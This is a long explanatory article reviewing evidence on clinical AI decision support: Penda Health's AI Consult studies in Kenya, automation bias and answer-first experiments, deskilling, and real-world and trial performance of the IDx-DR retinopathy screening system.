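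Version 2 also depends on what clinicians write down. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medication down. More seriously, the software can't warn about a symptom that nobody has recorded.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

In shadow mode, an AI runs on live cases and records its output without showing it to clinicians. During the 2025 study, Penda ran AI Consult this way for the clinicians who didn't have access to it, which let Penda count the alerts they would have received.

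Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red. If a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green. A visit left in red may mean that the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or disagreed with it.

At the start, 35–40% of visits ended in red, both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't (the shadow group). The alerts were therefore changing very little, although Penda's reviewers found them generally good. Without the shadow group, Penda might have concluded that clinicians were heeding the alerts, because 60% or more of visits didn't end in red.

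Penda then began what it called active deployment. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians on using the tool, and managers explained why it mattered. Penda also sent clinicians with AI Consult their left-in-red rates and their rankings among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. But both measures come from the AI itself, and they would also improve if clinicians had merely learned what to write to avoid a red alert. Judging whether care got better therefore requires independent reviewers.

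### The 2025 study: fewer errors, with coaching

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in the study, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

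The first month was an induction period, and the coaching began in March. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the AI group, relative to the group without AI:

| Type of error | First month | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. They were larger after Penda started coaching, but Penda had also spent the first month speeding up the software and removing false alarms, so coaching may not account for all of the improvement. Only clinicians with AI Consult received individual feedback, so the study in effect compared software plus management with neither.

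Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that about 35% of visits without AI had a diagnostic error and 57% had a treatment error. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high baseline rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the results. If only 10% of visits without AI had a diagnostic error, the same 16% relative reduction would prevent one error per 63 visits.

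The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a clinician who explains her decisions more fully may get better ratings for the same care. Visits with AI Consult were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

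OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, helped analyze the data and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. These ties are good reasons to want a more independent test, though the random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much bias could have affected the results.

Only about 40% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

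Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, including one death in each group. The patient who died in the group without AI was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult was running in shadow mode, so the clinician couldn't see its several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The software had recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts didn't appear reliably and Penda wasn't yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them.

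Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of AI Consult. A red alert before a death is weak evidence by itself, since nearly half of all visits without AI would have started with one. These two cases are more persuasive because the alerts were about the right organs. The review found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, but in three cases the advice failed to prevent a mistake by the clinician. One of these mistakes was prescribing a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester of pregnancy.

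### The 2026 trial: no clear change in treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reported a randomized trial of version 2. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

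The trial began in April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and the main analysis included 9,347 of their patients. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult until a few days before the trial began, and anything they learned from it would make the groups more alike.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know who had used AI, decided which events counted.

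Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This interval is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, but an uneven mix of clinics is a likely reason. They randomized clinicians rather than patients, and the clinicians in each group saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure, the group with more patients from those clinics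 will look worse. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall because half its patients come from the clinic with sicker patients, compared with a quarter of the other group. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, the estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average.

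The adjusted figure is the better estimate, at 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to 1 more, so it doesn't establish that AI Consult prevented any failures. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

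### Why better plans may not change two-week outcomes

In the same trial, physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had AI Consult. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for each of the three.

This might not show up as fewer treatment failures because most patients in primary care get better within two weeks even if the clinician makes a mistake. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is a treatment error, but the cold still goes away. The benefit of a correct diagnosis can also take months or years to appear. If Njeri had sent the infant with the heart defect home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and a 14-day follow-up might well have recorded a success.

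The effect on treatment failure could be small. Suppose AI Consult prevents a treatment error in one visit out of 14, as in the 2025 study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks. By this rough estimate, it would prevent one failure per 280 visits and lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.6%. That reduction would be worthwhile at four cents per patient, the model's cost in the trial, but a trial of fewer than 10,000 patients would probably not detect it.

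Better care can look worse if measured by how many patients seek care elsewhere. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medications sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. If a clinician correctly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may therefore go elsewhere.

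A less favourable explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in the diagnosis of malnutrition in young children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the cost of running the model. The trial's results are not enough to determine how much of the documented improvement reached patients.

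### What older research found about automatic delivery

Earlier research supported Penda's design. In 2005, Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed trials of decision support systems to find out which features made them work. According to *Can Electronic Tools Help Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, 68% of the systems significantly improved clinical practice. Systems that delivered advice automatically, as part of the clinician's normal work, succeeded more often than systems that clinicians had to consult.

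Later reviews partly support this. *The effectiveness of computerized clinical guidelines in the process of care*, from 2010, also linked automatic delivery within the workflow to better care. But *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings*, a 2009 review of outpatient care, found mixed results for what clinicians did. It found no evidence of an effect on patients' health, though few of the trials had studied this. The Kenyan results fit that pattern fairly well, with better ratings of clinicians' work and no clear change in how patients fared.

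Reviews like these compare different systems, so they have the same weakness as a comparison of AI Consult's two versions. An automatic system has to be connected to the patient's record, which could itself improve the advice and save the clinician typing. The mammography experiments by Hupse's group and Kunar avoided this problem by presenting the same kind of mark both automatically and on request, but they reached opposite conclusions about which was better.

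### Override rates, alert fatigue and 1,000 red alerts

Ray and colleagues pointed out that an override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or don't act on, means little unless you know whether the alerts were any good. Agweyu and colleagues had their panel assess both the advice and the clinician's response for 1,000 red alerts from the 2026 trial.

| What the panel assessed | Result |
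|---|---|
| AI's advice | 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate; 4.0% neutral; 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| Whether the clinician followed it | 19.5% fully; 57.3% partly; 23.2% not at all |
| Whether the clinician's response was justified | 28.4% justified; 71.6% not justified |

The panel judged clinicians' use of the alerts much less favorably than the 23% override rate would suggest. It found the response unjustified in 716 visits, although clinicians had ignored the advice entirely in only 232. So in at least 484 of those 716 visits, the clinician had followed at least some of the advice. Presumably the clinician had usually fixed one problem and left another, and a count of overrides would not show this.

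The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians. It judged each decision from the record, while the clinician had the patient in front of her and others waiting, and she may have known something she hadn't typed. Safe and appropriate advice also isn't always worth an interruption. Njeri said the AI's recommendations were helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. Because the panel looked only at red alerts, this part of the trial doesn't show how often the AI missed a serious problem.

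Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why clinicians rarely followed the advice fully. GPT-4o is far behind current models. A newer model would probably give fewer useless alerts, but most of the advice was already sound, and clinicians would still have to act on it.

It is unclear whether clinicians at Penda developed alert fatigue, though some complained of it in the 2025 survey. Ray and colleagues recommend identifying alert fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses. The average left-in-red rate showed no sign of this during the seven weeks of coaching. However, the rate rose again toward the end among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged from the tool.

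## Why clinicians accept wrong advice, and what reduces it

Penda's clinicians often failed to act on good advice. The opposite mistake, acting on bad advice, matters at least as much, because on-request consultation and automatic advice both rely on the clinician to catch the AI's errors.

Clinicians who follow wrong advice (a commission error) at least have a recommendation to check, but when they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it (an omission error), nothing prompts them to think of it.

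One cause of commission errors is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the pull of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, since the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. But moving that far does harm when the advice is worse than her own judgment.

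### How often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

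With AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side alone moved to the wrong side. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side and the AI's estimate was also correct. Around the threshold that affects testing, the AI therefore seems to have done slightly more harm than good.

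The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the risk from each piece of wrong advice was higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI. Tumor percentages are hard to judge by eye, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common (19 of 280 estimates with or without the countdown), but it raised their average error from 19 points to 28. The experts also relied on the AI more when they were short of time, giving its advice an average weight of 0.54 compared with 0.48. More experienced participants relied on it less. In the model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted, the weight was about 0.18 lower for experts with over 15 years of experience than for those with under five, though only two participants were in the junior group.

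*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
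|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Much of the gap between these effects and the far smaller 7% comes from how the researchers counted. The right-hand column covers only the cases with wrong advice, which were 30% of the 40 cases, whereas the 7% is a share of all estimates. A drop of 37 points in 30% of cases is a loss of about 11 points over all cases for the most experienced readers, and the loss for the least experienced is about 18 points. Even these figures overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column.

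Agreement with a wrong suggestion also doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the mistake, because a misleading case can lead the doctor and the AI independently to the same wrong diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in shadow mode, with its suggestions hidden from the doctor.

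When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. So most of the agreement would have occurred without any advice, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though the comparison group could not look anything up. At least one author works for Medsys AI, which makes the system.

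### Planted errors in LLM advice

Researchers can better isolate the effect of wrong advice by planting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

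All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that length doesn't eliminate automation bias. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The trial also shows that on-request consultation doesn't prevent automation bias. Doctors who ask for an opinion may be more inclined to believe it than those who get it unasked, though the trial didn't test that.

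Physicians did better in a study that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

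Omission errors have received less attention in these experiments, most of which put a suggestion on the screen for every case. *Tool and Tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of them from a field experiment at a Chinese hospital, in which 336 medical students decided whether nodules in 30 chest scans were cancerous. Some students had an AI that outlined the nodules and gave each a probability of cancer. Among students whose training hadn't included AI, those who used it raised fewer false alarms but caught a smaller share of the cancers than those who worked alone. A low probability may have reassured them when they should have kept looking. In Kunar's second mammography experiment, which fits this explanation, answering before any marks appeared helped mainly in images where the software had marked the wrong spot.

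### Explanations help only if clinicians can check them

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used the image-analysis models of the time to test whether clinicians can reject badly reasoned AI advice when the AI gives its reasons. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Healthcare Dive reports that an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with an image-based explanation.

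Jabbour's group also used models deliberately biased to misdiagnose certain kinds of patients consistently. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding image-based explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and researchers suggested that text might work better. About two-thirds of participants hadn't known that an AI model could be systematically biased.

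LLMs can explain their advice in text, and the format of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with the control group.

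When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis 63–80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw its step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning made mistakes easier to spot, while the list made doctors less likely to consider diagnoses that weren't on it.

The evidence for this mechanism is weak. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 65% with the list, so the comparison depends on four wrong answers in one format and seven in the other, not all about the same patients. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's advice was equally good or bad in every format. The skin study and Chanda's dermatology trial both found that a rationale or a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Step-by-step explanations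 also take longer to read, at about 190 words in this experiment compared with 60 for the single answer. The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful.

### Should the doctor answer first?

If anchoring is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have the doctor commit to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's. She can then compare the advice with her own reasoning and notice any disagreement. The study by Xu's group supports this, because people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

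*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested in 2026 how it matters whether the AI or the physician answers first. Seventy US physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases with a customized GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. These initial answers served as the no-AI comparison.

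| Who diagnosed | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | Not reported |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. When physicians saw the AI's opinion second, their scores on those parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

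This seems to contradict the case for answering first, but both results make sense if committing to an answer makes doctors more skeptical of all advice, good and bad. Suppose a doctor who sees the AI's answer first accepts 80% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice, while a doctor who answers first accepts only 65% and 20%. Now take 100 disagreements in which one of them is right:

| Who is right in the 100 disagreements | Correct decisions, AI first | Correct decisions, doctor first |
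|---|---|---|
| AI in 80, doctor in 20 | 76 | 68 |
| AI in 40, doctor in 60 | 68 | 74 |

With these made-up numbers, having doctors answer first helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 57% of disagreements. The AI in Everett's trial was clearly better than the doctors at these cases, so deferring to it more would have helped. As models improve, the average benefit of answering first should shrink, but it may still help where the AI's rare mistakes are dangerous or where the doctor knows something important that isn't in the record.

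A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it went first. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answer, but it didn't reliably do so. A physician who types in a wrong diagnosis may therefore get it back as a second opinion. Software could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has produced its own.

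Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case. That is tolerable for one difficult patient but would add about half an hour to a morning with twenty patients. Six of the 43 physicians asked to answer first didn't follow the procedure in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, even though they had volunteered for the study and had a facilitator available. Nevertheless, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work.

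Designers can also force a delay or make people request the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested both, as well as making people answer before seeing the advice, in an experiment where members of the public did a nutrition task. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Clinicians with a full waiting room would probably be even less patient, and may not use software that annoys them.

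Advice may also help less if it comes too late. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterward. Penda had a similar problem when its alerts arrived after clinicians had already explained the plan to the patient.

### Showing uncertainty and disagreement

Clinicians can't scrutinize every answer equally, so it would help them to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy score and traffic-light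 signal for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They got both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Other LLMs may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. If several models miss the same error, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong, which could make the doctor more confident in it. Glancing at a color takes the clinician little time, but the clinic has to pay for three more models to check each answer. It is also unclear how physicians would respond to the lights after months of use, when alert fatigue could set in.

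Everett's system instead summarized where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. It failed to show this summary in 10% of cases in which the physician answered first. Both groups could see the summary, so the trial didn't isolate its effect. Everett and colleagues point out that plain GPT-4 had produced no significant improvement in the earlier trial by Goh's group, which used the same cases and scoring. But Everett's participants also had more practice with AI. Only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

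A summary of disagreements gives the doctor more to read but directs her attention to the points in dispute. Nearly all physicians in both groups called the tool a valuable collaborative experience, though this may be partly because physicians who sign up for a study of AI are more likely to favor it.

### Doctors with AI often do no better than the AI alone

None of these remedies made clinicians working with AI clearly better than the AI alone. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 87%, slightly higher than both groups of physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Spitzer's experiment, the LLM alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physician-AI teams did not outperform medical AI alone.

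So on written cases, doctors now seem to reject or overlook good advice at least as often as they catch bad advice. This doesn't carry over directly to real patients, because the written cases in these experiments already contain the facts needed for the diagnosis. The doctor can't add what she would learn by talking to the patient and examining her. If the record of the woman with the urinary infection doesn't list her warfarin but she tells the doctor she takes it, only the doctor can correct the AI.

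### Do clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI?

A clinician can catch an AI's errors only if she can still do the task herself. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). Four Polish centers introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and doctors then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

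Doctors doing unaided colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures at first and in 22.4% of 648 later. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, the loss was large and fast.

But the study was observational, and other things could have changed at the same time. The centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, far more than in the first, so doctors may have had less time for each. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than without it in the first. This supports these explanations, because lost skill alone wouldn't easily account for the drop unless the software helped little.

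Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost an ability. Someone used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less carefully when the software is off. That would be just as bad for the patient, but it might be quicker to reverse. Following the doctors for some months after removing the software could show whether they had lost an ability or only changed their habits.

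The 2026 experiments don't settle the matter, because they test clinicians on a few cases rather than over months of practice. Medical Economics gives two reasons that doctors with AI do worse than AI alone, deskilling and experts' reluctance to trust an algorithm. Deskilling is a weak explanation for results from hour-long experiments, and reluctance fits them better.

There is also evidence that AI can teach. In the experiment by He and colleagues, half the students attended a 25-minute workshop in which the lecturer went through ten cases with the AI's annotations, while the others studied without the annotations. When both groups later read scans unaided, those who trained with AI scored a modest 22 points higher on a scale from −300 to 300 that combined accuracy and confidence, but they caught a smaller share of the cancers. Students who had AI in both training and diagnosis did best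 overall and caught more cancers. Compared with students who had AI only during diagnosis, they accepted more of its correct advice but no more of its wrong advice.

These students were beginners, tested soon after the workshop, so the experiment is better evidence about gaining a skill than about keeping one. Penda's experience is closer to routine practice, and its clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts over several weeks. When an alert follows the clinician's own decision, she has to think the case through first, whereas polyp-detection software marks possible polyps while she is still looking.

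On-request consultation might protect skill for the same reason, since the doctor handles most cases alone and usually has a diagnosis in mind before she asks. But if she consults the AI on every difficult case, she may lose practice at the cases where her judgment is weakest. No published study seems to have tested this. A study would need to assign clinicians to on-request advice, automatic advice or no AI for several months, then measure how well all of them work without AI.

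## Autonomous image reading: diagnosis without a clinician

No clinician checks the individual results of an autonomous diagnostic system. Its makers therefore limit its use, typically to one disease, one kind of image and one group of patients, so that they can measure how often it is wrong before clinics rely on it.

The best-known example is IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore. It lets a primary care clinic test for diabetic retinopathy without an eye specialist. The disease damages the retina and is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined on the recommended schedule. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

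### From photograph to referral

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Clinic staff check that the patient is eligible. The FDA's authorization covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.
2. A staff member takes two photographs of each retina.
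3. One algorithm checks the photographs for focus, color, exposure and whether they show the right part of the retina. If they fail, the staff member tries again, if necessary after giving the patient drops that widen the pupils.
4. A second algorithm looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these signs into a yes or no: does the patient have more than mild retinopathy? The company locked the software before the trial, so the threshold for a yes was the same for everyone.
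5. After a yes, the patient should see an eye specialist. After a no, she comes back for another test in a year. If her photographs never pass the quality check, the system defers, and a human has to examine her eyes.

The specialist examines everyone who arrives with a referral, so a false alarm gets a second look. If the system misses the disease, the patient goes home with a negative result and nobody looks at her photographs.

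### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff ran the system after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist reading center graded them.

The reading center found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of the 819 patients who had both a grade and an AI result, and the AI flagged 173 of those 198. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. Most of the 25 cases it missed were less advanced. The AI flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease.

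An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to clinic staff taking worse pictures than professionals, and partly to a tougher comparison, since the reading center's pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had a sensitivity of only 33–73% on the same grading scale, though with different patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but an outside center did the grading.

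### When the photographs aren't good enough

In the pivotal trial, the AI gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose images the reading center could grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI gave a result for only 63.4% of 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. Examiners couldn't get a full set of images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%.

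The German rules were stricter. Nobody received pupil-widening drops, which about a quarter of patients in the pivotal trial had needed, and examiners couldn't retake photographs after the software had rejected them. Results also depended on the examiner's skill. The software rejected 47% of a medical student's examinations on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months.

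The patients who got no result were on average about 15 years older than those who got one, and they more often had cataracts or small pupils. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, examiners failed to get a full set of images from 37%. An accuracy figure that covers only usable photographs leaves such patients out. Deferral is safe only if the clinic makes sure that patients without a result see a human. A clinic that only records "no result" could lose track of some of its sickest patients.

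### A worked example: 128 misses per 10,000 people

Suppose a health system tests 10,000 people with diabetes, 10% of whom have more than mild retinopathy. Everyone gets a usable photograph, and the AI performs as it did in the pivotal trial:

| | With the disease (1,000) | Without it (9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| AI refers | 872 | 837 |
| AI clears | 128 | 8,163 |

The AI misses 128 people. A negative result is still right about 98.5% of the time, mainly because most people don't have the disease. At the 23.8% prevalence that Abràmoff and colleagues report for their trial, the same AI would miss about 305 people per 10,000.

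Annual testing gives the AI another chance to detect disease it missed, but the results from one year to the next aren't independent. If the AI missed the disease because of something unusual about a patient's retina, it may miss it again the next year. But the disease may have progressed by then, and the AI rarely missed advanced cases.

### Getting patients to the eye clinic

A correct referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a diabetes visit or education and a referral to an eye clinic. All 81 people in the AI group got a result, while 22% of the referral group completed an exam within six months.

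The AI referred 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those (64%) saw an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but the comparison favors the AI because its patients had just learned that they might have eye disease, whereas the others only knew they were due for a routine exam. About 15 of the 25 referrals were also false alarms, based on the AI's 100% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity against a retina specialist's review of the images. The system's authorization didn't cover patients this young.

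Two African trials make a fairer comparison because both groups in each were screened. In Tanzania, 35.9% of people who needed a specialist attended within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). In Rwanda, 51.5% attended when they heard an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader, as *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports. The benefit probably comes from giving patients an answer before they leave. An on-site eye specialist could do the same, but few clinics have one.

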